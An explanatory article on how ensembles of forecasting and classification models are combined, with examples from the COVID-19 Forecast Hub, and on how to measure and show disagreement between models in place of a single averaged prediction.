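# Showing Decision-Makers the Full Spread of Model Predictions Instead of an Average

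## Ensembles and why their predictions are usually averaged

In statistics and machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models used to predict the same thing. The people who run an ensemble rarely show decision-makers every prediction. Instead, they average the predictions, take the median, or count votes, and pass on a single result. Both mathematics and a good track record support this practice.

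A model here is any procedure, usually a computer program, that takes in information about a case and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a number, such as how many people with COVID-19 a state's hospitals will admit next week, or a choice from a fixed list of answers. Each answer on the list is a class, and a model that chooses among classes is a classifier. A program that classifies photographs of skin might have three classes: benign, cancer and infection. Most classifiers give each class a predicted probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities add up to 1. An output of 0.7 for benign, 0.2 for cancer and 0.1 for infection ranks benign first but still gives cancer a one-in-five chance. Models that forecast quantities can also express uncertainty, typically as a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time.

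### Where the members come from

Each model in an ensemble is called a member, and the simplest way to get several is to train one model repeatedly. Training a neural network starts from random settings and runs through the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. With a new seed, the same code and data produce a slightly different model. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained 100 copies of each of ten image classifiers on each of three datasets. The copies of one network often differed a good deal on individual images, even though they gave almost the same mix of high and low probabilities across a whole dataset.

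Builders can also give each member a different sample of the training data, or train each new member on the cases that earlier members got wrong. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes these as the two most common schemes. Other ensembles combine models with different architectures, or internal designs. Some consist of models from separate research teams, each with its own data sources and assumptions. Anyone who puts the same question to several companies' language models has an ensemble too.

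### Mean, median and majority vote

An ensemble's predictions are usually combined into a summary forecast by taking their mean or a weighted mean. The mean is the sum of the predictions divided by their number. With classifiers, the members' probabilities are averaged for each class, such as benign, cancer and infection, and the class with the highest average is chosen. A weighted mean gives some members more influence, usually those with a better record.

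The median is the middle prediction when all of them are sorted by size, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of members is even. It differs most from the mean when one member is badly wrong. If five models forecast 10, 12, 14, 16 and 1,000 deaths, the mean is 210.4 and the median is 14.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams each week, began by averaging them and switched to the median in July 2020. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) found that the two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but that the mean occasionally failed badly because of a single extreme forecast. In February 2021, after a backlog of old deaths was added to Ohio's figures all at once, the teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude. Each team submits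 a whole range as well as a best guess, and the Hub takes the median separately at each point of the range, so the combined forecast also has a range.

A majority vote applies only to classes. Each member's top-ranked class counts as one vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

### Why combining reduces error

Suppose two models forecast 10 and 20, and the outcome is 16. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. The mean forecast is 15, and its squared error is 1. The difference, 25, equals the variance of the two forecasts, because each lies 5 away from their mean and 5 squared is 25.

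The same subtraction works for any set of forecasts and any outcome. For forecasts $q_1, \dots, q_m$ with mean $\bar{q}$, and outcome $y$,

$$(\bar{q} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(q_i - \bar{q})^2.$$

The error of the mean prediction equals the members' average error minus the variance of their predictions around that mean. Wood and colleagues credit this result to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994.

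*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line, using only school algebra. Each member's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the outcome, so $q_i - y = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (\bar{q} - y)$. Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces a cross term that contains the average of $q_i - \bar{q}$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel (here, −5 and +5). The average squared error therefore equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean, and moving the variance to the other side gives the identity. The proof also works with unequal weights, provided that they add up to 1 and every average uses them.

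A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never does worse than its members do on average. This holds in every case, for good models and bad ones, whether or not their errors are independent. Someone who has five models, cannot tell which is best and picks one at random should expect the average error. Taking the mean does better than that whenever the models differ, and the improvement grows as their predictions get further apart.

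Wood and colleagues warn that the identity holds only for squared error combined with the arithmetic mean, and that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. A weaker guarantee covers many other ways of scoring. If the penalty curves upwards like a bowl, the mean prediction's penalty is no greater than the members' average penalty.

Wang and Wang make a more basic objection. They argue that beating the average member is no achievement, because people want to beat the best one. Had the outcome in the example been 20, the second model would have been exactly right and the mean would have missed by 5. Averaging probabilities does even worse on a single case, where some member always does at least as well as the average, because the average probability for the correct class lies between the lowest and the highest member's.

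Nobody can pick the best member in advance, because it changes from case to case and is known only after the outcome. Wang and Wang themselves prove that, for copies of one network that differ only in their seeds, the average does at least as well over a whole dataset as the best single copy. The copies perform almost equally well overall but make mistakes on different images.

For majority votes the classic argument is a piece of probability. Take five classifiers, each right 80% of the time, whose mistakes are independent of one another. The vote is certain to be right if at least three of the five are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five:

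- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

If five independent models are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. With eleven such models, the majority is right almost 99% of the time. Voting can also reduce accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, five independent models that are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 32% of the time.

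The 94% is an idealised figure, because real ensemble members rarely err independently. They tend to share data and methods, as *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) points out for the Forecast Hub's models.

### The record of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub shows how much of this advantage remains in practice. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Anyone could submit predictions, using any method. Every week the Hub combined the latest submissions, and the CDC used the result in its public statements about the pandemic.

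The main evaluation covers forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models, including the Hub's combined forecast. Their score rewards narrow ranges that contain the outcome. They compared each model with a baseline that carries the latest week's deaths forward. The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline (a relative score of 0.61). Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline, and one of those had more than three times the baseline's error.

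The best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64, only slightly worse than the combined forecast. But the combined forecast was more consistent. It was the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 locations, and the only one to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts. Yet it produced the best forecast less often than any other model. This is roughly what one would expect of a median, because some individual model is likely to be closer to the truth on any given occasion, but the model that does best one month may be near the bottom the next. The combined forecast's stated uncertainty was also fairly accurate. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of three individual models did so less than 50% of the time.

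A separate group, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), reached a similar conclusion by another method. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, they applied a technique for checking human experts to 22 individual models' forecasts of deaths in 2021. Most of the models did worse than a naive baseline, and many gave narrow ranges that missed the actual number of deaths. The CDC's combined forecast performed well.

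The combined forecast was weakest when the epidemic changed direction. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the combined forecast did the same. In its worst week for four-week-ahead forecasts, in early December 2020, 15 of 26 models beat it.

New cases were harder to forecast than deaths. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that ensembles again outperformed other approaches, but only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, 95% ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Combining models cannot remove an error that most of them share, as CDC's plain-language guide to the present Hub, *Behind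 the Model*, acknowledges. The Hub now forecasts hospital admissions and still takes the median of all submitted models.

Several groups have tried to improve on that simple method by favouring members with a good recent record, with mixed results. Ray and colleagues found that such weighting improved forecasts of deaths but worsened forecasts of cases. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) found that, for influenza admissions between 2022 and 2025, at least one weighted version beat the plain median every season, but it was not consistently the same one. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt ensembles of many sizes using forecasts from the Hub's European counterpart. Selecting the best recent performers gave no particular advantage.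 Adding members did help, usually most when going from two to four, so even a small ensemble can capture much of the benefit.

The strongest recent challenge to the Hub came from AI-written software. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites forecasting code to improve its score. The paper reports an average error score of 26 for the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, against 29 for the Hub's combined forecast. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) showed that this comparison was unfair, because the Google model used corrected hospital data that the Hub's teams did not have at the time. Where the corrections were negligible, the two forecasts performed equally well.

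The following season Google's researchers entered forecasts in real time, which removed the problem. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that these forecasts matched or beat the CDC hubs' combined forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus. By then the researchers were combining many AI-written models into an ensemble instead of selecting a single model for each forecast.

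All of these scores measure how close a forecast comes to the outcome, averaged over many weeks and places. But if half the members forecast a surge and half a decline, a hospital manager deciding whether to postpone surgery next month has reason to want to know that, and to know which assumption divides them, even if the median is the best single number available. The challenge is to tell decision-makers what the models disagree about without giving up accuracy on average.

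## What a mean, a median or a majority vote discards

Suppose that five models, M1 to M5, classify the same scan as benign, cancer or infection. The scan is imaginary, and these are the probabilities, followed by the three usual summary forecasts:

| | Benign | Cancer | Infection | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | benign |
| M2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | benign |
| M3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | benign |
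| M4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | cancer |
| M5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | cancer |
| Majority vote | 3 votes | 2 votes | 0 votes | benign |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | cancer |
| Median of each class | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | benign |

The ensemble contains two groups of models, but none of the summary forecasts shows this. M1, M2 and M3 put cancer near zero and divide most of their probability between benign and infection. M4 and M5 put cancer at 80% or more.

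Benign wins the vote 3 to 2. A vote discards how strongly each model favours its top class, so M3's 0.50 for benign counts as much as M4's 0.90 for cancer. It also discards second choices, so infection gets no votes, although three of the five models give it at least a 40% chance. Publishing the count along with the winner would reveal the split, but the count would be the same if M4 and M5 had favoured cancer only slightly.

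The mean puts cancer narrowly first. A doctor who saw only the mean would probably read it as near-total uncertainty, since three equally likely classes would each get 0.33. But no model gave probabilities that close to equal. Five models that each gave 0.35, 0.37 and 0.28 would produce the same mean.

The median probability of cancer is 0.05, the middle value of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 and 0.90. It would still be 0.05 if M4 and M5 had given 0.06 or 0.99. The median is insensitive to extreme values, which protects a forecast of deaths from a single outlier but here discards the predictions of two of the five models. It does this whether those models are broken or their predictions reflect something real.

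A mean can rank a class first when no individual model does. Suppose that one model gives benign, cancer and infection probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45, and another gives them 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45. The means are 0.275, 0.275 and 0.45, so infection ranks first. Anyone who trusts the two models equally should consider infection the most likely diagnosis, because both models give it 45% and each gives the other's top class only 5%. A majority vote would tie benign with cancer and give infection no votes. But the mean still hides the tenfold difference between the models' probabilities for cancer.

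### Two kinds of uncertainty in one average

An average also merges two kinds of uncertainty with different causes. Within-model uncertainty is the uncertainty in a single model's prediction, as when M3 gives benign 0.50 and infection 0.45. Between-model uncertainty comes from differences among the models' predictions, which are visible only when someone compares them.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, use forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, to distinguish uncertainty within a model's prediction from disagreement between models. Every known method forecasts El Niño less well through the northern spring. A good model should therefore spread its probabilities widely then, and a wide spread doesn't mean that a better-informed model exists. Disagreement between models, by contrast, arises because the training data allowed several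 answers and different models settled on different ones.

McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks on climate simulations to predict which of four phases the Pacific would be in for each of the next 24 months. They combined the members in the standard way, by averaging their class probabilities, but also measured separately how much the members disagreed and how uncertain each member's predictions were. When they tested the networks on a simulated warmer climate unlike the training data, disagreement rose along with the errors, while the uncertainty within each member's predictions became a less reliable guide to the errors.

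The mean for the scan would be the same if all five models gave roughly equal probabilities to the three classes, but the next step would be different. In that case the image might not contain the answer, and a different test would be the natural choice. When two groups of models contradict each other, as they do here, it makes sense to ask first what in the image led to M4 and M5's predictions.

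### Two ways to average forecasts of a quantity

Forecasts of a quantity require a further choice. Suppose two models forecast the same quantity, and each represents its uncertainty as a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a variance of 1. One is centred on 0 and the other on 4.

For any value $x$, the linear pool averages the models' probabilities that the outcome will be $x$ or less. At $x = 2$, the first model gives 97.7% and the second 2.3%, so the pool gives 50%. For classes, the linear pool is the ordinary mean of the models' probabilities for each class.

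Quantile averaging, also called Vincentization, averages values. For any probability $p$, it takes the value that each model expects the outcome to stay below with that probability, and averages those. At 97.5% the two values are 1.96 and 5.96, so the average is 3.96. If $F_i(x)$ is member $i$'s probability of an outcome up to $x$, and $Q_i(p)$ is the same curve read in the other direction, the two methods for $m$ members are

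$$F_{\text{pool}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_i(x), \qquad Q_{\text{avg}}(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q_i(p).$$

They produce very different forecasts from the same two curves:

| | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | two peaks, near 0 and 4 | one peak, at 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of an outcome between 1 and 3 | 16% | 68% |
| Chance of an outcome above 5 | 8% | 0.1% |

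*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) gives a pool's variance as the average of its members' variances (within-model uncertainty) plus the variance of their means (between-model uncertainty). Here that is 1 + 4 = 5. Quantile averaging of normal curves gives another normal curve whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members', so it omits the between-model part. The averaged curve puts 68% of its probability on a range to which each model assigned a low probability.

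Readers can tell from the pool that the models disagree only if they see the whole curve. The pool's 95% range runs from about −1.6 to 5.6, and a reader given only those two numbers would naturally assume that values near the middle were the most likely.

Taking the median of the models' forecasts at each quantile, as the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub does, can completely remove the minority's forecast. If three models forecast the same distribution centered on 0 and two forecast the same distribution centered on 4, the median is exactly the distribution centered on 0.

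Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the models differ. The linear pool treats each forecast as a possible future, while quantile averaging treats the forecasts as noisy estimates of one distribution and their differences as errors to cancel out.

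Researchers compared the linear pool with quantile averaging in a simulated epidemic in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different rates of transmission, and in one version of the experiment, two also assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wanes. Over a year, the disease could die out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases in total, or persist, with 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool had a peak in each of those ranges. Quantile averaging put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that neither assumption about immunity predicted. The researchers then generated outcomes from ten possible versions of the truth, and the linear pool scored better than quantile averaging on 84% of those outcomes.

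Quantile averaging did slightly better, however, at predicting the number of cases in the worst week, winning on 54% of outcomes overall. That week comes early, before immunity has time to wane, so the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the four models' rates, their differences were like noise around a correct value, and quantile averaging did better on 71% of outcomes.

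Either method can mislead a hospital. Howerton and colleagues point out that using the pool when forecasts differ only because of noise exaggerates the chance of an extreme outcome, which may lead to unnecessary drastic measures. Averaging quantiles when the forecasts describe distinct futures makes extreme outcomes look too unlikely. In the example with two bell curves, the chance of exceeding 5 differs almost sixtyfold between the methods.

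### Which method forecasts better

For ensembles of neural networks, quantile averaging often performs better. The main study, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), compared the two methods on 12 data sets, with three types of network and seven ways of generating the members. Both methods generally scored better than the average member. They scored nearly the same for two of the network types, but for the third, which forecasts a histogram, quantile averaging scored better about three times out of four. It also tended to do better on larger data sets, and further corrections for bias and width often improved its forecasts.

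The linear pool did better when the members were overconfident, meaning their ranges were too narrow, as often happens with networks trained on little data. On one data set with only 506 examples, two of the network types gave overconfident forecasts. Pooling widened these forecasts and made them well calibrated, so that their stated uncertainty matched their actual errors.

Some arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose two models each have a forecast variance of 1, their squared errors also average 1, and their central forecasts usually lie half a unit either side of their mean. The variance between them is then 0.25. The mean's squared error equals the models' average squared error minus this variance, so it averages 0.75. The pool's variance is the models' variance plus the variance between them, or 1.25. That is too high by 0.5, twice the variance between the models. Quantile averaging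 gives a variance of 1, which is too high by 0.25.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves for a large family of scoring methods that if the members of a linear pool are realistic about their own errors on average, the pool is underconfident by twice the average disagreement. The paper also shows that, under mild conditions, quantile averaging cannot preserve perfect calibration either.

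The same arithmetic shows when the pool's extra width is justified. In the example with curves centered on 0 and 4, the variance between the central forecasts is 4, so the models' squared errors must average at least 4 whatever the outcome, but each model reported a variance of only 1. Models that regularly disagree this much are overconfident, and pooling their forecasts partly corrects the overconfidence.

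The two methods can also be almost equally accurate and still differ in how reliable their ranges are. *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting* (2022) tested ensembles of four networks on 554 days of German prices. With the more flexible of two types of curve, the average error score was 1.304 for the pool and 1.299 for quantile averaging. The researchers also checked, for each of the 24 hours of the day, whether the 50% range contained the price about half the time. It did for 14 hours with quantile averaging but only one with the pool.

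No single way of combining public health forecasts is consistently best. Shandross and colleagues, whose tutorial gives the variance formula, report that a simple linear pool tends to be too wide for short-term disease forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, where models were more overconfident, a linear pool that excluded the most extreme values did best.

Weighting the members by past performance can also lose information, since a weight of zero removes a model. Higgins, Du and Smith (2018), in *On the Design and use of Ensembles of Multi-model Simulations for Forecasting*, studied this with four imperfect models of a simple chaotic equation. The weights were stable when learned from 2,048 past forecasts, but when learned from 40, about as many as seasonal weather forecasters have, they varied greatly and useful models often received zero. With the same 40 cases to learn from,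 combining the models still usually beat relying on the one that appeared best.

All these studies compare ways to produce a single forecast for publication. They average scores over many cases, so a method can score well while hiding a split in the case at hand. The electricity study notes that pooling two curves that lie far apart may leave a gap in the middle, and treats quantile averaging as the more robust alternative. That is reasonable for its four networks, which were trained on the same prices and may differ by little more than luck. But if one model predicts a shortage and another predicts a surplus, the gap is what an electricity buyer most needs to see. Schulz and colleagues similarly caution that when members use different models or data, a forecast with several peaks might better represent what could happen. A publisher can use quantile averaging for the headline forecast and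 show the members as well.

### The prediction-instability theorem

Small changes in the models' probabilities can also switch the class chosen from a combined prediction. Suppose that M1 and M2 each move 0.07 from infection to benign, so that both now give 0.62, 0.05 and 0.33. The mean becomes 0.378 for benign and 0.370 for cancer, and the ensemble's answer switches from cancer to benign, even though every model ranks the three classes as before and none has changed its probability of cancer.

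*Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles* (Kedziora, 2024) begins with a similar case. Three decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple tests, score two inputs. All three give class 1 a 0.40 on both inputs. They give class 2 scores of 0.34, 0.35 and 0.50 on the first input, and 0.36, 0.35 and 0.50 on the second. The average for class 2 rises from 0.397 to 0.403 and overtakes class 1, although no tree's ranking of the two classes changes.

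Recalibrating the models can have the same effect. Engineers often use temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens a classifier's probabilities to match its real accuracy. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that applying the same scaling to every member keeps each member's top class but can change the ensemble's. For the scan, one such softening takes the square root of every probability and rescales each model's three results to add up to 1. The mean for cancer falls to 0.34 while benign stays at 0.35, so benign becomes the ensemble's top class. Averaging first and scaling afterwards avoids this.

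Kedziora proves that a different combining rule cannot solve the problem completely. The theorem covers tasks with at least three classes and members that are able to produce any ranking of them. Under those assumptions, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- No single member settles every choice between two classes.
- If every member scores one class above another, the ensemble chooses it over the other.
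- The ensemble switches from one class to another only if at least one member reverses its own ranking of the two.
- Removing classes that the ensemble did not choose leaves its choice unchanged.

The proof adapts Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1951 result about voting. It shows that under any rule meeting the last three conditions, one member determines every outcome.

The condition about removing classes rules out cycles. Suppose the ensemble chose benign over cancer, cancer over infection and infection over benign. Whichever class it chose from all three would lose to one of the others once the third was removed, which the condition forbids. So if benign beats cancer and cancer beats infection, benign must beat infection. The condition about switching means the choice between two classes can depend only on how each member ranks those two.

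Now let all five members rank benign above cancer. The ensemble must choose benign. Reverse the members' rankings one at a time until all five put cancer first, and the ensemble must choose cancer. At some point a single reversal tips the result. Say that it is the third member's. (The full proof also handles ties.) Then consider two sets of rankings:

| Members | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
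| First and second | cancer, infection, benign | cancer and infection in any order, then benign |
| Third | benign, cancer, infection | cancer, benign, infection |
| Fourth and fifth | benign, cancer, infection | benign, then cancer and infection in any order |

In the first set, only two members rank cancer above benign, which is short of the tipping point, so benign beats cancer. Every member ranks cancer above infection, so cancer beats infection. Because the rankings can't contain cycles, benign must also beat infection.

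In the second set, the third member has moved cancer above benign, so cancer now beats benign. Each member ranks benign and infection as it did in the first set, so benign still beats infection, and therefore cancer beats infection. The other four members could rank cancer and infection either way, so the third member's ranking alone determined that result. Repeating the argument with the classes in other roles shows that the same member's ranking determines the result for every pair, which breaks the condition that no single member settles every choice.

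Averaging with positive weights breaks the condition about switching, as the scan and the decision trees show. Learning the weights from data does not help. A negative weight can make the ensemble contradict a unanimous ranking, and putting all the weight on one model means that model alone determines every decision.

Majority voting also breaks the condition about switching. If M1 and M2 each moved 0.10 from benign to infection, infection would become their top class and the vote would be cancer 2, infection 2 and benign 1. Cancer would overtake benign even though every model still ranked those two as before. Voting can also fail to respect unanimity when classes tie, although Kedziora states that it always does so. If only M1, M2 and M3 voted, cancer and infection would tie at zero votes, even though all three models put infection far ahead of cancer.

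When a class is ruled out, the class that leads can depend on whether the remaining probabilities are rescaled before or after averaging. Suppose a blood test rules out infection. If a technician deletes infection from each model's output, rescales the other two probabilities to add up to 1 and then averages, benign leads cancer by 0.58 to 0.42. If the technician averages first and then deletes infection and rescales, cancer leads by 0.51 to 0.49.

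Kedziora concludes that ensembles can give different answers for nearly identical inputs, or after retraining that barely changes the members, and that this makes them harder to explain. The theorem proves that any combining rule fails for some combinations of scores, but not how often this happens. Real inputs are certain to produce those combinations only if the members' scores can together take every possible value. Copies of one network that agree on most images may rarely produce scores close to those combinations. With only two classes and an odd number of members, majority voting meets all four conditions, apart from ties. The problem also disappears if all members always rank the classes in the same order, as they would if unlimited data led each of them to the true ranking, but members that never disagree add little to one another.

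Some switches of this kind are arguably not faults. The condition about switching forbids the ensemble from considering how strongly each member favours a class, but that strength is evidence. A rise in M1's and M2's probability of benign is a reason to take benign more seriously. A single classifier also changes its answer abruptly when two classes have nearly equal probabilities. In the decision-tree example, the average for class 2 rose by less than 0.01, and the answer jumped only because the ensemble had to choose one class. The theorem applies to rules that choose a class, so it does not cover a display that lists every member's probabilities. A doctor looking at such a list before and after M1 and M2 shifted would see two slightly higher numbers for benign and the same two models still indicating cancer.

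## Measuring disagreement across models and classes

With one scan and five models, a reader can easily see that M4 and M5 contradict the other three. Hospital staff with ten thousand scans can't inspect a table for each, so they need a numerical measure of model disagreement to rank the scans by. Researchers use several such measures, which can produce different rankings of the same scans.

### Votes, pairs, ranges and variances

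The simplest measure is the vote share, the percentage of members that rank a class first. For the scan, benign has 60%, cancer 40% and infection 0%.

Pairwise disagreement is the percentage of pairs of models whose top classes differ. Five models form ten pairs. M1, M2 and M3 each differ from M4 and M5, so 3 × 2 = 6 pairs disagree, or 60%. This is the chance that two different models picked at random would give the patient different diagnoses. The other four pairs agree, but some agreement is unavoidable when five models choose among three classes, because the most even split, 2–2–1, still leaves two agreeing pairs. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales agreement so that 0 is the most even split possible and 1 is unanimity. The scan's score is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

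Vote shares and pairwise disagreement, like a majority vote, leave out how strongly each model favours its top class. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, criticise many existing measures for discarding this confidence.

The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives a class. It is easy to explain, and it shows the gap in the cancer predictions, from 0.05 to 0.90. But it depends on only two members, so one broken model can set either end of it, and adding members can widen it but never narrow it. It would also be the same if four models had given cancer 0.05 and one had given it 0.90.

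Variance uses every member's prediction. For cancer, three models are 0.32 below the mean of 0.37, M4 is 0.53 above it and M5 is 0.43 above it, so the variance, which is the average of the squared distances, is 0.155. Variance does not show whether the predictions form two clusters or spread out evenly. It is also small when models disagree about rare events. If one model gives a fatal reaction a 0.1% chance and another gives it 2%, the variance is about 0.0001, despite the twentyfold difference.

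The variance for one class can be set beside the uncertainty within the members' predictions. A yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. For one class with mean probability $\bar{p}$,

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

As in the formula for a linear pool's variance, the left side is the total, the next term is the average within-model uncertainty and the last is the disagreement. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses this split in preference to the more common one based on entropy. On the scan it gives:

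| | Benign | Cancer | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Range | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.90 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| Variance between models | 0.051 | 0.155 | 0.029 |
| Disagreement as a share of the class's total variance | 22% | 66% | 14% |

Disagreement between the models accounts for two thirds of the uncertainty about cancer and one seventh of the uncertainty about infection. A doctor can see from the last row which diagnoses the models disagree about.

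### Splitting the entropy

Entropy gives one number for all the classes together. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, it is 1 bit for a 50/50 prediction, and it reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.585 bits.

The entropy of the mean prediction splits into two parts, much as variance does. Write $p_{ik}$ for member $i$'s probability of class $k$ and $\bar{p}_k$ for the mean. Because $\bar{p}_k$ is an average over members, the entropy of the mean is

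$$H(\bar{p}) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log_2 \bar{p}_k.$$

Subtracting the members' average entropy leaves

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(p_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\log_2\frac{p_{ik}}{\bar{p}_k}.$$

The inner sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when a member's prediction equals the mean. The entropy of the mean therefore equals the members' average entropy plus their disagreement, measured as their average divergence from the mean.

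| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| Divergence from the mean (bits) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The mean prediction for the scan has an entropy of 1.575 bits, almost the maximum for three classes. About a third of that (0.542 bits) comes from disagreement between the models, and the other 1.033 bits is the average entropy of their individual predictions.

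The split distinguishes cases that look identical after averaging. If five models all assign 50% to benign and 50% to cancer, the mean is 50/50 and its entropy is 1 bit. The models' average entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If three of six models assign 100% to benign and the other three assign 100% to cancer, the mean is again 50/50 with an entropy of 1 bit, but the models' average entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit.

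Small ensembles distort this measure. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite ensemble can't produce every combination of the two terms. Five members that are each certain of one of three classes can split in only five ways, from 5–0–0 to 2–2–1, so their disagreement must be 0, 0.72, 0.97, 1.37 or 1.52 bits.

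When members are confident and nearly unanimous, the two terms also rise and fall together. Suppose four models are certain a case is benign and the fifth gives cancer a 10% chance. The average entropy is 0.09 bits and the disagreement is 0.05 bits. With two classes, no other set of five predictions with the same total uncertainty has more disagreement. Christensen and colleagues prove this kind of limit for two classes and support it with simulations for more than two.

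Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, so this arithmetic helps explain why disagreement made up a smaller share of the total, about 20%, in the largest networks that Christensen and colleagues trained. The share rose as they added members. Comparing the disagreement of two ensembles is therefore risky if they differ in their number of members or in how confident those members are.

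### Whether the two terms are two kinds of uncertainty

Many researchers interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and would remain however much data the models had. They interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, survey attempts to make this distinction precise. If this interpretation were right, a hospital could use the two terms to decide whether to collect more training scans or accept that scans alone can't settle the question.

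Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but argue that the disagreement term measures conflict, which is different from ignorance. If a learner knows nothing about a disease, so that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the split attributes only 0.28 bits to lack of knowledge and 0.72 to chance. A learner who is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, but can't tell which, knows more, yet the split attributes the full 1 bit to lack of knowledge.

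Wimmer and colleagues also object that the average entropy depends on what the models have learned, so it can't measure chance alone. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available pictures. The noise in the pictures stayed the same, but in three of four experiments the average entropy fell as the training data grew. When they added noise by reducing the pictures to 3 by 3 pixels, the accuracy of their ensembles fell sharply while disagreement stayed very low.

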